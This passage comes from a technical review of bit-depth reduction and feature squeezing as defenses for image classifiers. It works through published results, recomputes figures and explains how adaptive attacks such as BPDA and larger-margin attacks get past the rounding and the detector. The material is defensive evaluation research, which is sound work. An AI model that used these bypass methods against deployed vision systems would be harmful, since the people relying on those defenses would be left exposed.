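| Basic iterative | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞, next class | 81.1% | 98.1% |
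| All eleven attacks | 44.6% | 84.5% |

The detector's weakest result is against FGSM, the attack that needs the least computation. The percentages are consistent with 10 detections among 48 successful FGSM images (own arithmetic). A sample of that size leaves the exact rate uncertain, but it is enough to show that the detector missed most of them. This follows from the repair results. If rounding leaves the wrong label in place, the network gives much the same wrong answer before and after rounding, so the score stays low. Like the repair, the detector depends on the filters disturbing the attack, but it can also succeed when the prediction changes from one wrong label to another.

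On MNIST, 1-bit rounding combined with a median filter detected 98.15% of successful attacks, including every FGSM image, and wrongly rejected 3.98% of clean images. On ImageNet, the best combination detected 85.94% of successful attacks overall but only 43.4% of FGSM images, and wrongly rejected 8.33% of clean images.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 49 false alarms and fewer than one correct alarm per 1,000 images (own arithmetic). These rates apply only to attacks that don't take the detector into account. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists feature squeezing among the methods that adaptive attackers routinely bypass.

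### Sixteen levels on MNIST

Hummel and colleagues rounded pixel values to 16 levels, which restored much less robustness on MNIST than the 1-bit rounding described above. The gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 points over five random starts of PGD at ε = 0.15, so randomness in the attack does not explain its size.

The pixel values may explain the result almost exactly. With 16 levels, the spacing is 1/15, so a black pixel raised to 0.15 rounds to 2/15, or 0.133. A white pixel lowered to 0.85 rounds to 0.867, also a change of 0.133. Since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, rounding would reduce a perturbation of 0.15 to 0.133 almost everywhere. The network should then perform about as well as it does without the defense under PGD at ε = 0.133.

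Hummel and colleagues' own results allow a check. They measured 75.14% at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% at ε = 0.15, and 0.133 is two-thirds of the way between:

75.14 − (2/3) × (75.14 − 32.47) ≈ 46.7

The measured value after rounding was 46.56%; the prediction is this report's own calculation. A smooth curve through the four nearest perturbation budgets gives 46.9%, so the match does not depend on linear interpolation between the two points.

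This remains a hypothesis, because Hummel and colleagues give the number of levels but no rounding formula. If their code used a spacing of 1/16, the black pixel would be at 0.125 and the predicted accuracy would be 53.8%, which fits much worse. The closeness of the match is probably also partly luck. PGD does not move every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, although any black pixel that ends between 0.10 and 0.167 rounds to 0.133. Gray pixels follow no single rule. A perturbation that PGD found at 0.15 and rounding then shrank may also be slightly weaker than one found directly at 0.133.

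If the hypothesis is right, 89% of the perturbation remained on black and white pixels. Accuracy rose by 14 points only because the network's accuracy changes very steeply with perturbation size at this budget. This is consistent with the even-spread calculation, because MNIST pixels are at the two ends of the scale and are all rounded in the same direction.

The direction of rounding depends on the budget, so the same 16 levels could also help the attacker. At ε = 0.17, a black pixel raised by the full budget is 2.55 spacings above zero and rounds up to 0.20. The table extends our calculation to several budgets, and we interpolated any values that Hummel and colleagues did not measure.

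| Budget ε | Black pixel after attack and rounding | PGD accuracy without rounding | Predicted accuracy with 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 97.6% | about 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 93.9% | about 88% |
| 0.11 | 0.133 | about 67% | about 47% |
| 0.15 | 0.133 | 32.5% | about 47% |
| 0.17 | 0.200 | about 22% | about 6% |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 6.0% | about 6% |

By this estimate, rounding would lower accuracy by about 16 points at ε = 0.17 and by about 20 at ε = 0.11. Only the row for 0.15 is backed by a measurement. Repeating the experiment at 0.11 or 0.17 would take little work and be a fairly decisive test, since a defense that only removed noise should not reduce accuracy at either value of ε.

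One other result weakly supports this. In their master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks And Defense Mechanisms In Deep Learning*, Saidani and Khoudour (2025) rounded attacked MNIST images to 3 bits, and accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 rose only from 49.59% to 49.85%. With 3 bits, a black pixel raised to 0.30 rounds to 0.286, so 95% of the perturbation would survive. Interpolating their FGSM results gives a predicted accuracy of 50.4% at ε = 0.286 (own arithmetic).

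However, the thesis is poor evidence. It gives the same table of results for 3-bit rounding and for Gaussian noise, so it is unclear which defense produced them. The classifier's accuracy under PGD also stays at exactly 47.18% after rounding, after JPEG compression and after a filter on the network's confidence. Three unrelated defenses are unlikely to leave the same number of 10,000 images correctly classified, so the code may never have applied them to the PGD images.

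### Three ImageNet networks and a very small budget

The most striking recent claim about static attacks is that the value of rounding depends on the network's architecture. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, compared ResNet50 with two networks for small devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The two small networks save computation with depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels in a second step. Mukta and colleagues chose 500 images that all three networks classified correctly, attacked them with FGSM, and applied 4-bit rounding. At ε = 0.001, they report these recovery rates:

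- ResNet50: 52.23%
- MobileNetV2: 16.30%
- EfficientNetB0: 0.20%

They conclude that preprocessing fails on depthwise-separable networks and that anyone relying on it there is effectively unprotected. Not relying on preprocessing is reasonable advice for any network, but several details undermine the comparison behind their claim that it fails on depthwise-separable ones.

The paper's formula for the recovery rate divides by all attacked images, but the reported rates fit a division by successful attacks only (246 of 471 for ResNet50 and 74 of 454 for MobileNetV2, own calculation). The choice of denominator makes little difference to the ranking.

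#### A perturbation too small to survive

Mukta and colleagues scale pixels to [−1, 1], so a change of 0.001 is about an eighth of a gray level, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to store.

Rounding to 4 bits should also erase a change of an eighth of a pixel level. The 4-bit thresholds all lie halfway between two whole numbers, so a change that small cannot move a whole-number pixel value across a threshold. The attacked image would round to the same picture as the clean one, and the network would give both the same label.

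EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy after 4-bit rounding was 57.0%, so it should also have labeled 57.0% of the attacked images correctly after rounding, but the reported figure is 0.20%. Either the pixels did not start at whole numbers, or the attacked images differed from the clean ones by more than the stated ε.

#### Signs of unequal and altered images

The peak signal-to-noise ratios in the paper help distinguish these possibilities. Changing every pixel value by an eighth of a gray level gives about 66 decibels, but Mukta and colleagues report 51.16 for both ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, almost exactly the ratio that results when half of the values differ by one full gray level. Code that converts pixel values to whole numbers by dropping the fraction would produce this pattern, since a value lowered from 100 to 99.87 becomes 99, while one raised to 100.13 returns to 100.

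The same assumption reproduces all eight reported ratios to within 0.2 decibels if ε was on the [0, 1] scale for ResNet50 and the [−1, 1] scale for MobileNetV2 (own calculation).

| Stated ε | ResNet50, reported | ResNet50, calculated | MobileNetV2, reported | MobileNetV2, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.16 | 51.14 | 51.16 | 51.14 |
| 0.01 | 40.04 | 40.00 | 44.18 | 44.15 |
| 0.05 | 26.28 | 26.19 | 31.91 | 31.85 |
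| 0.1 | 20.19 | 20.00 | 26.28 | 26.19 |

If this reading is right, ResNet50 received twice the perturbation that MobileNetV2 did at every stated budget, so the same stated ε describes a different attack on each network. This does not explain the gap between them, because ResNet50 recovered more often despite the larger perturbation. This reading also suggests that the pixels started at whole numbers, which the argument about the thresholds requires.

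The networks may also have received the truncated images, in which case half of the values would have been one gray level too dark. Darkening by one gray level moves only one in 17 whole-number values across a 4-bit threshold, so about 3% of all values would have rounded to a different 4-bit level (own arithmetic). The rounded attacked images would still have been nearly identical to the rounded clean ones.

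The recovery rates at ε = 0.001 may therefore mostly measure how well each network classifies 4-bit images. MobileNetV2's results fit this explanation. It recovered 25.55% of images with 5 bits but only 16.30% with 4, as expected if the damage from rounding is the main obstacle. If the surviving perturbation were the main obstacle, coarser rounding should have helped, as it did on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy after rounding would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports it only for EfficientNetB0.

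Something else seems to have gone wrong with EfficientNetB0. The signal-to-noise ratio for its attacked images is 4.56 decibels at every budget, which means they typically differ from the originals by 59% of the full brightness range (own arithmetic). Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling and exclude it from their image-quality comparison, but they keep its accuracy results. FGSM fooled the network on all 500 images at the smallest budget, and no defense restored correct classification for more than 0.6% of them at any budget. If the attacked images were on the wrong pixel scale, that would explain all of these results, because the network would fail on them even without a perturbation. Running the attack code with ε = 0 would show whether that happened.

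*Feature Squeezing* had already tested preprocessing on a network with depthwise-separable convolutions, so the claim that nobody had done so is mistaken. Mukta and colleagues list its architectures as ResNet and DenseNet, but its ImageNet network was a MobileNet, which uses these convolutions. Rounding did little against FGSM on that network, consistent with Mukta and colleagues' conclusion, but it raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack from 0% to 66%, so a depthwise-separable design does not by itself prevent recovery. Whether it makes recovery harder is still an open question, and answering it would require equal perturbations, correctly scaled images and more than three networks.

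#### A detector pointed the wrong way

Mukta and colleagues then propose to make use of the failure by using preprocessing to detect adversarial images, with the same score as in *Feature Squeezing*. Their rule flags an image as adversarial if preprocessing changes the prediction by more than a threshold. In support, they argue that preprocessing disrupts EfficientNetB0's predictions on clean images but leaves its predictions on attacked images largely unchanged.

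These two statements conflict. If attacked images keep their predictions and clean images do not, the clean images get the high scores and the rule flags them. Reversing the rule to flag small changes would not fix this, because EfficientNetB0 still labels 57.0% of clean images correctly after 4-bit rounding and 89.2% after 6-bit rounding. Many of those predictions presumably change little, so the reversed rule would reject many clean images too.

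The paper also never measures the score. Because almost no attacked images return to the correct label, it infers that their predictions hardly move, but an image can move from one wrong label to another and get a very high score. In *Feature Squeezing*, 1-bit rounding disrupted clean CIFAR-10 images so heavily that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997 out of a possible 2 to keep false alarms near 5%. At that threshold, the detector caught 1.3% of successful attacks.

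## Testing the defense against an attacker who knows about it

An adaptive attacker computes the perturbation on f(T(x)), the network f with the rounding T applied to its input. FGSM and PGD initially fail on this combination because the gradient of T is zero almost everywhere, so their failure is not evidence of robustness.

### Why ordinary PGD stalls

By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is the network's gradient at the rounded value multiplied by the slope of T at the original value. The graph of T is a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where T jumps and has no slope. Backpropagation therefore returns zero for every pixel. As He and colleagues point out, a small change to the input does not change the output.

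When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the clean image and PGD returns its random starting point, however many steps it runs. A tester who overlooked this would be measuring PGD accuracy on slightly noisy images. With 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the result would probably be close to the clean accuracy of 98.76%, because random noise pushes few pixels past the threshold. Chen and colleagues worked around the zero gradient and measured 75.39% accuracy on the same defended network at ε = 0.3.

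This is gradient masking in a very simple form. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe three ways in which a defense can cause it:

- An operation such as rounding leaves the gradient missing or wrong, which they call a shattered gradient.
- Randomness in the defense makes every gradient different.
- A very long computation makes gradients shrink toward zero or grow without limit.

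"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) found masked gradients in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses it examined. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing slope

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduces backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients. BPDA keeps the real rounding in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

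The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This is reasonable because a rounded image resembles the original. The approximation is then

∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = T(x)

In other words, the attacker rounds the image, computes the ordinary gradient there, and uses it to change the unrounded image. Combined with PGD, each step goes as follows:

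1. Round the current image to get T(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at T(x).
3. Move every pixel of the unrounded image by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip to the budget and to [0, 1].
4. Round the new image, classify it, and keep it if the label is wrong.

The attacker has to keep the unrounded image between steps, because rounding it each time would erase any step shorter than half the level spacing. The table shows how small steps accumulate for the three-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 1.5). It follows image A under 1-bit rounding with ε = 0.21 and three steps of 0.07, starting from the clean image (own example).

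| Step | Unrounded pixels | Rounded pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.15, 0.70, 0.70) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.08, 0.77, 0.63) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.01, 0.84, 0.56) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.00, 0.91, 0.49) | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |

The score does not change for two steps, and then the third pixel crosses the threshold and the prediction changes. PGD with the true gradient would not have moved from its starting point.

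Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warn that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because the direction of each step is slightly wrong. They also found that using the substitute in both passes was far less effective against two other defenses, and failed completely against one of them. It is also less effective against rounding, because using the identity in both passes removes the rounding and leaves only the static attack.

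The code is short, and ready-made versions exist. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a toolbox for the PyTorch library, includes a wrapper that lets a tester supply the substitute function without changing the rest of the attack.

#### A smoother staircase

Chen and colleagues used a substitute that looks more like the real rounding. For levels c₁ to c_k, it is a weighted average in which nearby levels count most:

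g(x) = Σ cₜ e^(−a|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−a|x − cₜ|)

The constant a (α in the paper) sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. As a grows, g approaches the staircase T. The paper's experiments used a = 10 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for the other datasets. With two levels and a = 10, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20x)), an S-shaped curve. Its slope is 5 at the threshold and about 0.0009 at black (own calculation).

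Using this curve instead of the identity probably made no difference to their tests of plain rounding. The curve has a positive slope at every pixel value from 0 to 1, so it changes the size of each gradient component but not its sign (own derivation), and PGD under an L∞ limit uses only the signs. The choice would matter for an attack that uses gradient sizes, or for codes that represent whole colors, where changing one color channel can affect all three.

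### Finding adversarial examples by repeated random starts

Warren He and colleagues attacked rounding in 2017, before BPDA. They ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the network without rounding. After each step, they rounded the intermediate image and checked whether the network misclassified it. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The optimizer did not account for rounding, so the attack succeeded only if one of the intermediate images happened to be misclassified after rounding.

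They sampled 100 MNIST test images, dropped any the network misclassified, and measured the L2 norm of the successful perturbations, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The attack succeeded on every remaining image at each bit depth except 2 bits, where it succeeded on 99%. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows each mean L2 norm divided by the mean for unreduced images.

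| Bits | Mean L2 change | Relative to no reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| 8 (no reduction) | 1.38 | 1.00 |

With three or more bits, rounding had no clear effect on the size of the perturbation. At 1 bit, the attacker needed a perturbation 2.8 times as large, but the attack still succeeded on every image. This is consistent with the 75.39% that Chen and colleagues measured, because He and colleagues did not limit how much any one pixel could change. A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 to have any effect at 1 bit, and an L2 change of 3.86 is enough to raise about 60 black pixels by that much (own arithmetic). An L∞ budget of 0.3 does not allow any of those changes.

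On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits raised the mean L2 size of the attacker's change from 0.214 to 0.945, but every attack again succeeded. Over an image's 3,072 values, the root-mean-square change rose from about 1.0 to 4.3 gray levels (calculated here from the L2 figures). He and colleagues still describe the larger change as imperceptible.

The figure of 0.945 is almost certainly too high. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues attacked a detector that compares predictions on the original image, a 3-bit version and a smoothed version, and they needed a mean change of only 0.601. An image evades this detector only if all three versions get nearly the same wrong prediction, so its 3-bit version will nearly always fool the classifier. Evading rounding alone therefore cannot be much harder than evading the detector, and the search that produced 0.945 must have missed smaller perturbations.

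He et al. also tried searching directly among rounded images. Their method, Gumbel-Softmax reparameterization, gives each pixel a probability for every level, draws a level at random, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. It succeeded on every image but needed larger changes, with a mean of 7.49 at 1 bit on MNIST. Part of the increase is unnecessary, because the method outputs an image that is already rounded, and rounding alone moves a clean digit by 2.57 at 1 bit. An attacker could reduce the change by setting each pixel to the value closest to the original that still rounds to the same level.

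### What remains under BPDA

Chen and colleagues ran the most useful adaptive tests, because they fixed an L∞ budget and reported clean accuracy beside every result. None of the networks in the table was trained on rounded images.

| Dataset and training | Levels | Budget ε | Clean accuracy with rounding | Under attack, no rounding | Under attack, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, natural | 2 | 0.3 | 98.76% | 0.00% | 75.39% |
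| MNIST, adversarial | 2 | 0.3 | 98.18% | 92.72% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 2 | 0.1 | 77.18% | 0.00% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 2 | 0.1 | 82.68% | 71.53% | 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 16 | 2/255 | 92.71% | 4.20% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16 | 8/255 | 87.09% | 45.50% | 47.11% |
| Traffic signs, natural | 16 | 8/255 | 97.15% | 7.83% | 13.88% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 16 | 8/255 | 93.85% | 74.34% | 75.66% |
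| ImageNet subset, natural | 16 | 1/255 | 92.80% | 27.50% | 30.60% |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial | 16 | 4/255 | 96.10% | 5.20% | 11.80% |

On color images, rounding to 16 levels (4 bits) adds 1.3 to 6.6 points of accuracy. The naturally trained CIFAR-10 network gains 2.5 points, which is about 3% of the images the attack had fooled (own calculation). Under a static attack of about the same size, 4-bit rounding restored the correct label for 23% of the fooled images on a different network. The difference supports the earlier explanation that recovery under a static attack depends on the attacker computing the gradient at the wrong image.

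Even the small gains may be partly an artifact of the test. Chen and colleagues used the same number of attack steps on all networks, but they used exact gradients against the undefended networks and approximate gradients against those with rounded inputs. Attacks with approximate gradients are usually weaker, which alone could explain the 1.6-point gain on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet result for the naturally trained network comes from a single attack step, so it is weak evidence of robustness with or without rounding.

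Choosing the levels to fit the data did not change this on CIFAR-10. Under attack, the naturally trained network classified 7.60% of images correctly with 300 color codes picked from the dataset's most common colors, and 8.56% with 300 codes chosen by k-medoids clustering. On Fashion-MNIST, the same clustering with only two levels raised accuracy under attack from 38.07% to 48.44% and clean accuracy from 77.18% to 82.45%.

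#### The large gain on MNIST

MNIST is the exception because few of its pixels lie near the 1-bit threshold. The improvement from 0.00% to 75.39% was measured against BPDA, which takes the defense into account. However, 75.39% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a second result in the same experiment suggests that the BPDA attack could have been stronger.

Rounding raised the adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy under attack to 97.32%. Chen and colleagues then continued the network's adversarial training on rounded images, which should have helped, but accuracy under attack fell to 92.89%. A plausible explanation is that the original network had not trained on black-and-white images, so its gradients at those images were poor, and retraining made them more useful to the attacker.

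With 16 levels, as in the test by Hummel and colleagues, knowing about the rounding would help an attacker little. If their levels were multiples of 1/15, a black pixel raised by at most 0.15 could not round to more than 0.133, the nearest level, so rounding would leave most of the perturbation in place. The earlier estimate of about 47% accuracy at this budget should then also hold for an adaptive attack, or be slightly too high because gray pixels can move further (own estimate).

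#### The retrained two-level CIFAR-10 network

One CIFAR-10 result looks much better than the others. After Chen and colleagues retrained their naturally trained network on images with two levels per channel, it classified 80.38% of clean images correctly. Under attack at 2/255, it classified 46.44% correctly, compared with 4.20% for the undefended network.

Most of this improvement comes from better recognition of two-level images. Before retraining, the network correctly classified 38.30% of clean images and 18.05% of attacked images, so it kept 47% of its clean accuracy. After retraining, it kept 58% (own arithmetic). The remaining protection may be explained by how few pixel values an attacker can push across the threshold. At a budget of two gray levels, only values of 126, 127, 128 and 129 can cross it. If pixel values are evenly spread, that is 48 of the 3,072 values in an image. At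 8/255, the count would be 192 (own arithmetic), so accuracy should be much lower at that budget.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the attack found most of the errors within reach. First, it ran for only 40 steps, and Chen and colleagues mention no restarts, while Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Second, the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the rounded image, but here each value can only jump between zero and full brightness. Even if a small increase in a value would hurt the classifier, a jump of 255 gray levels may not. With 16 levels the jumps are only 17 gray levels, so the approximation should be much better.

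A simple search without gradients would test this. The tester lists the roughly 48 values that can cross the threshold, tries flipping each one, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. This takes at most 1,176 classifications for an image with 48 such values (own arithmetic). The search could miss flips that work only in combination, but it would not have BPDA's particular weakness. Until someone runs such a test, 46.44% is best read as a loose upper limit.

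Chen and colleagues also found a limit to adversarial training. When they used it to retrain a CIFAR-10 network on images reduced to 50 color codes, the network's accuracy under attack reached nearly 100% on the training images but stayed below 50% on the test images.

### A guarantee against every attack

Chen and colleagues also computed a certificate, a lower bound on robust accuracy that no attack within the budget can break. It works because rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs to the network:

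1. For each pixel, list every level to which the pixel could round after a change of at most ε.
2. Form every combination of those levels across the image.
3. Classify all the combinations.
4. Certify the image if the network gives the correct label every time.

At ε = 0.15, an attacker cannot raise image A's first pixel above 0.30 or lower either of the other two below 0.55, so 1-bit rounding always produces (0, 1, 1). This rounded image scores 0.5 and is classified correctly, so image A is certified.

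At ε = 0.21, the second and third pixels can each fall to 0.49 and round to 0, so there are now four possible combinations of rounded values (own example).

| Rounded image | Score | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1 | No |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No |

The certificate fails, and (0, 1, 0) is the same rounded image that BPDA reached in three steps.

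Chen and colleagues skipped any MNIST image with more combinations to check than the limits given earlier (2^25 to 2^30) and counted it as uncertified. The table's two columns leave out only these images.

| Budget ε | Certified | A combination caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% |

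The drop from 96.43% to 4.31% therefore comes mostly from images that Chen and colleagues skipped because the calculation required too much computation. At ε = 0.3, they checked 433 images, and the certificate failed on only two. The checked images were probably the easiest, since few of their pixels lie near the threshold, so the result does not show that the skipped images are safe.

These figures almost certainly belong to the adversarially trained network. With no perturbation, 98.1% of images passed, which matches that network's clean accuracy of 98.17% rather than the naturally trained network's 98.81%. Chen and colleagues also plot the certificate against attack results for the adversarially trained network with rounding. The 96.43% therefore reflects rounding and adversarial training together, and the certified share might be lower for the naturally trained network.

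An algorithm also chose the levels, so they were not exactly those of 1-bit rounding. It picked the most common pixel value in the training images, then the most common value more than 0.6 away from it. On MNIST these should be close to black and white. Accuracy under attack was 97.24% with these levels and 97.32% with ordinary rounding, so the substitution probably matters little.

At ε = 0.1, the certificate bounds robust accuracy on the test images tightly, between 96.43% and the clean accuracy of 98.17%. The lower bound exceeded 94.18%, the best certified accuracy Chen and colleagues knew of in 2019. After allowing for sampling error, they put the guaranteed robust accuracy on new digits of the same kind at 94.97%. At ε = 0.3, the certificate is much less informative, with a range from 4.31% to 97.24%.

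Chen and colleagues use an idealized model to explain the role of the network. In the model, pixel values cluster around a few true levels, and an algorithm can find each level to within ν. If the true levels are more than 16ν apart and the values stay close enough to them, rounding turns any perturbation of up to 5ν into an error of at most ν per pixel. The network then has to withstand a perturbation only one-fifth as large, but the result gives no guarantee for a network that cannot.

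### Getting past the detector

To evade Xu, Evans and Qi's rounding-based detector, an attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies the same way with and without each filter.

He and colleagues ran two copies of the network during the attack, one on the original image and one on a median-filtered version, and weighted their gradients equally. They left the rounded version out of the gradient because it would contribute nothing, but included it in the detector's score. On MNIST, every attack succeeded against 1-bit rounding combined with a 2 × 2 median filter. The mean L2 change was 4.76, about 23% more than for rounding alone, and the mean score was 0.209, below the detection threshold of 0.3076.

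Every attack also succeeded on CIFAR-10. The adversarial images had a mean detector score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images, although a higher score is meant to indicate an adversarial image.

An attacker may not need to account for the detector. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) computed stronger attacks on the undefended network. They raised ε for the basic iterative method. For the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and EAD, a variant that also penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes, they raised the margin by which the wrong label must outscore the correct one. An image misclassified by a larger margin is more likely to keep its wrong label after filtering. The table shows untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts.

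| Dataset | Attack | Evaded the detector | Mean largest change | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 100% | 0.900 | 10.17 |
| MNIST | EAD, margin 10 | 24% | 0.879 | 2.29 |
| MNIST | EAD, margin 30 | 95% | 0.957 | 3.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative | 100% | 0.070 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, margin 10 | 32% | 0.033 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, margin 50 | 96% | 0.130 | 1.42 |

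#### The reply that strong attacks are visible

The detector's designers responded to He and colleagues by rerunning the attack with a different MNIST network and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when untargeted and to 24% when the attacker had to produce the least likely label. The designers also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and that many of the resulting images were suspicious or unrecognizable. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3, the untargeted success rate was 1%.

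The objection is partly fair, because an attack with no limit on the perturbation does not show that a defense fails within a limit. Sharma and Chen's results on MNIST have the same limitation. Their basic iterative attack reached its best success rate only at ε = 0.9, and they concede that those digits look clearly distorted. But the clipped test is weak evidence for the defense. The attack had searched for a small L2 change, which on MNIST means large changes to some pixels, and clipping removes most of those changes. A fair test would search for perturbations within the 0.3 limit from the start.

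The EAD attack with a margin of 30 had a mean total change of 20.17, about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. A person would notice the changes but could probably still read the digit.

Sharma and Chen's evidence is less convincing on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative attack evaded the detector every time at ε = 0.07, or about 18 gray levels. They describe this distortion as minimal, but it is more than twice the usual limit of 8, and they do not report the success rate at that limit.

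The designers suggested randomizing the 1-bit threshold. When they drew it at random around 0.5, the success rate of untargeted attacks fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised it to 46.5%, but needed larger perturbations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use a more general method for random defenses, expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step. Ten draws per step were enough to give useful gradients against a different randomized defense, so optimizing against three fixed thresholds is a fairly mild test of a random one.

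### How to recognize a weak test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five patterns that suggest masked gradients. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results for all five on its own defense, providing a useful example of a healthy outcome. The last column of the table gives the expected outcome of running PGD directly through the rounding function without BPDA (own reasoning).

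| Expected if the attack works | Accuracy in the 2021 example | PGD straight through rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | 44.83% after 40 steps, 76.81% after one | Fails, because extra steps do nothing |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | 44.83% against 70.13% | Fails, because examples from the bare network work better |
| An unlimited budget reduces accuracy to zero | 0% | Fails, because random noise leaves some correct guesses |
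| Random sampling finds no errors that PGD missed | None in 100,000 samples per image | Probably fails, because PGD tried one random point |
| A larger budget fools more images | 26.59% at 16/255, 8.12% at 64/255 | May pass, because the random start gets noisier |

These checks would reveal if a tester had forgotten about the zero gradient. They are less effective at detecting a working attack that misses many errors. The defense in the example passed all five checks, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points lower than 40-step PGD did.

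*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) extends the list to seven. One addition is that gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones. This check is particularly useful for coarse rounding, where a search over individual pixel flips could do better than BPDA.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also treats a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks as a warning sign. It found such a gap in two published defenses, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. Against Adversarial Interpolation, PGD did not reduce accuracy to 0% even with no limit on the perturbation. The gap alone is weak evidence of gradient masking, however, because PGD also beat FGSM by 28 points at ε = 0.15 on the undefended MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, where nothing was masking the gradient.

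Passing a checklist has often not been enough to show that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defenses are incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks need tuning by hand for each defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the same cycle of proposed and broken defenses continues, and that no defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

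Bit-depth reduction needs less tuning than most defenses, at least when it keeps many levels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed it on ImageNet by substituting the identity function for it when computing gradients. They report a final accuracy of 0% only for the strongest of the five image transformations in that test, under a root-mean-square change of 0.05, or about 13 gray levels. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) tested bit-depth reduction and five other preprocessing defenses. After 50 rounds of BPDA, accuracy was below 5% for all of them except Feature Distillation, the defense based on JPEG compression.

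## Other preprocessing defenses and adversarial training compared

Bit-depth reduction is one of many filters a defender can put in front of a classifier. Several others restore much more of the accuracy lost to static attacks on photographs, but most of their published results cover only static attacks. Adversarial training changes the network's weights, not the image, so an attacker has no filter to overlook.

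### Median and non-local smoothing

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 × 2 window holds the gray levels 50, 52, 55 and 230, the two middle values are 52 and 55. The implementation in *Feature Squeezing* takes the larger one, so the pixel becomes 55 and the outlier disappears. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area (11 × 11 pixels in the version shown below) for patches that resemble the one around the pixel, and averages them.

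Xu, Evans and Qi tested both filters on the same attacked images as rounding. The attacker ignored the filters in every case.

| Dataset and filter | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.84% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding | 93.11% | 21% | 29% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 89.29% | 38% | 56% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local | 91.18% | 27% | 46% | 80% |
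| ImageNet, none | 69.70% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit rounding | 68.00% | 5% | 4% | 66% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 65.40% | 22% | 28% | 75% |
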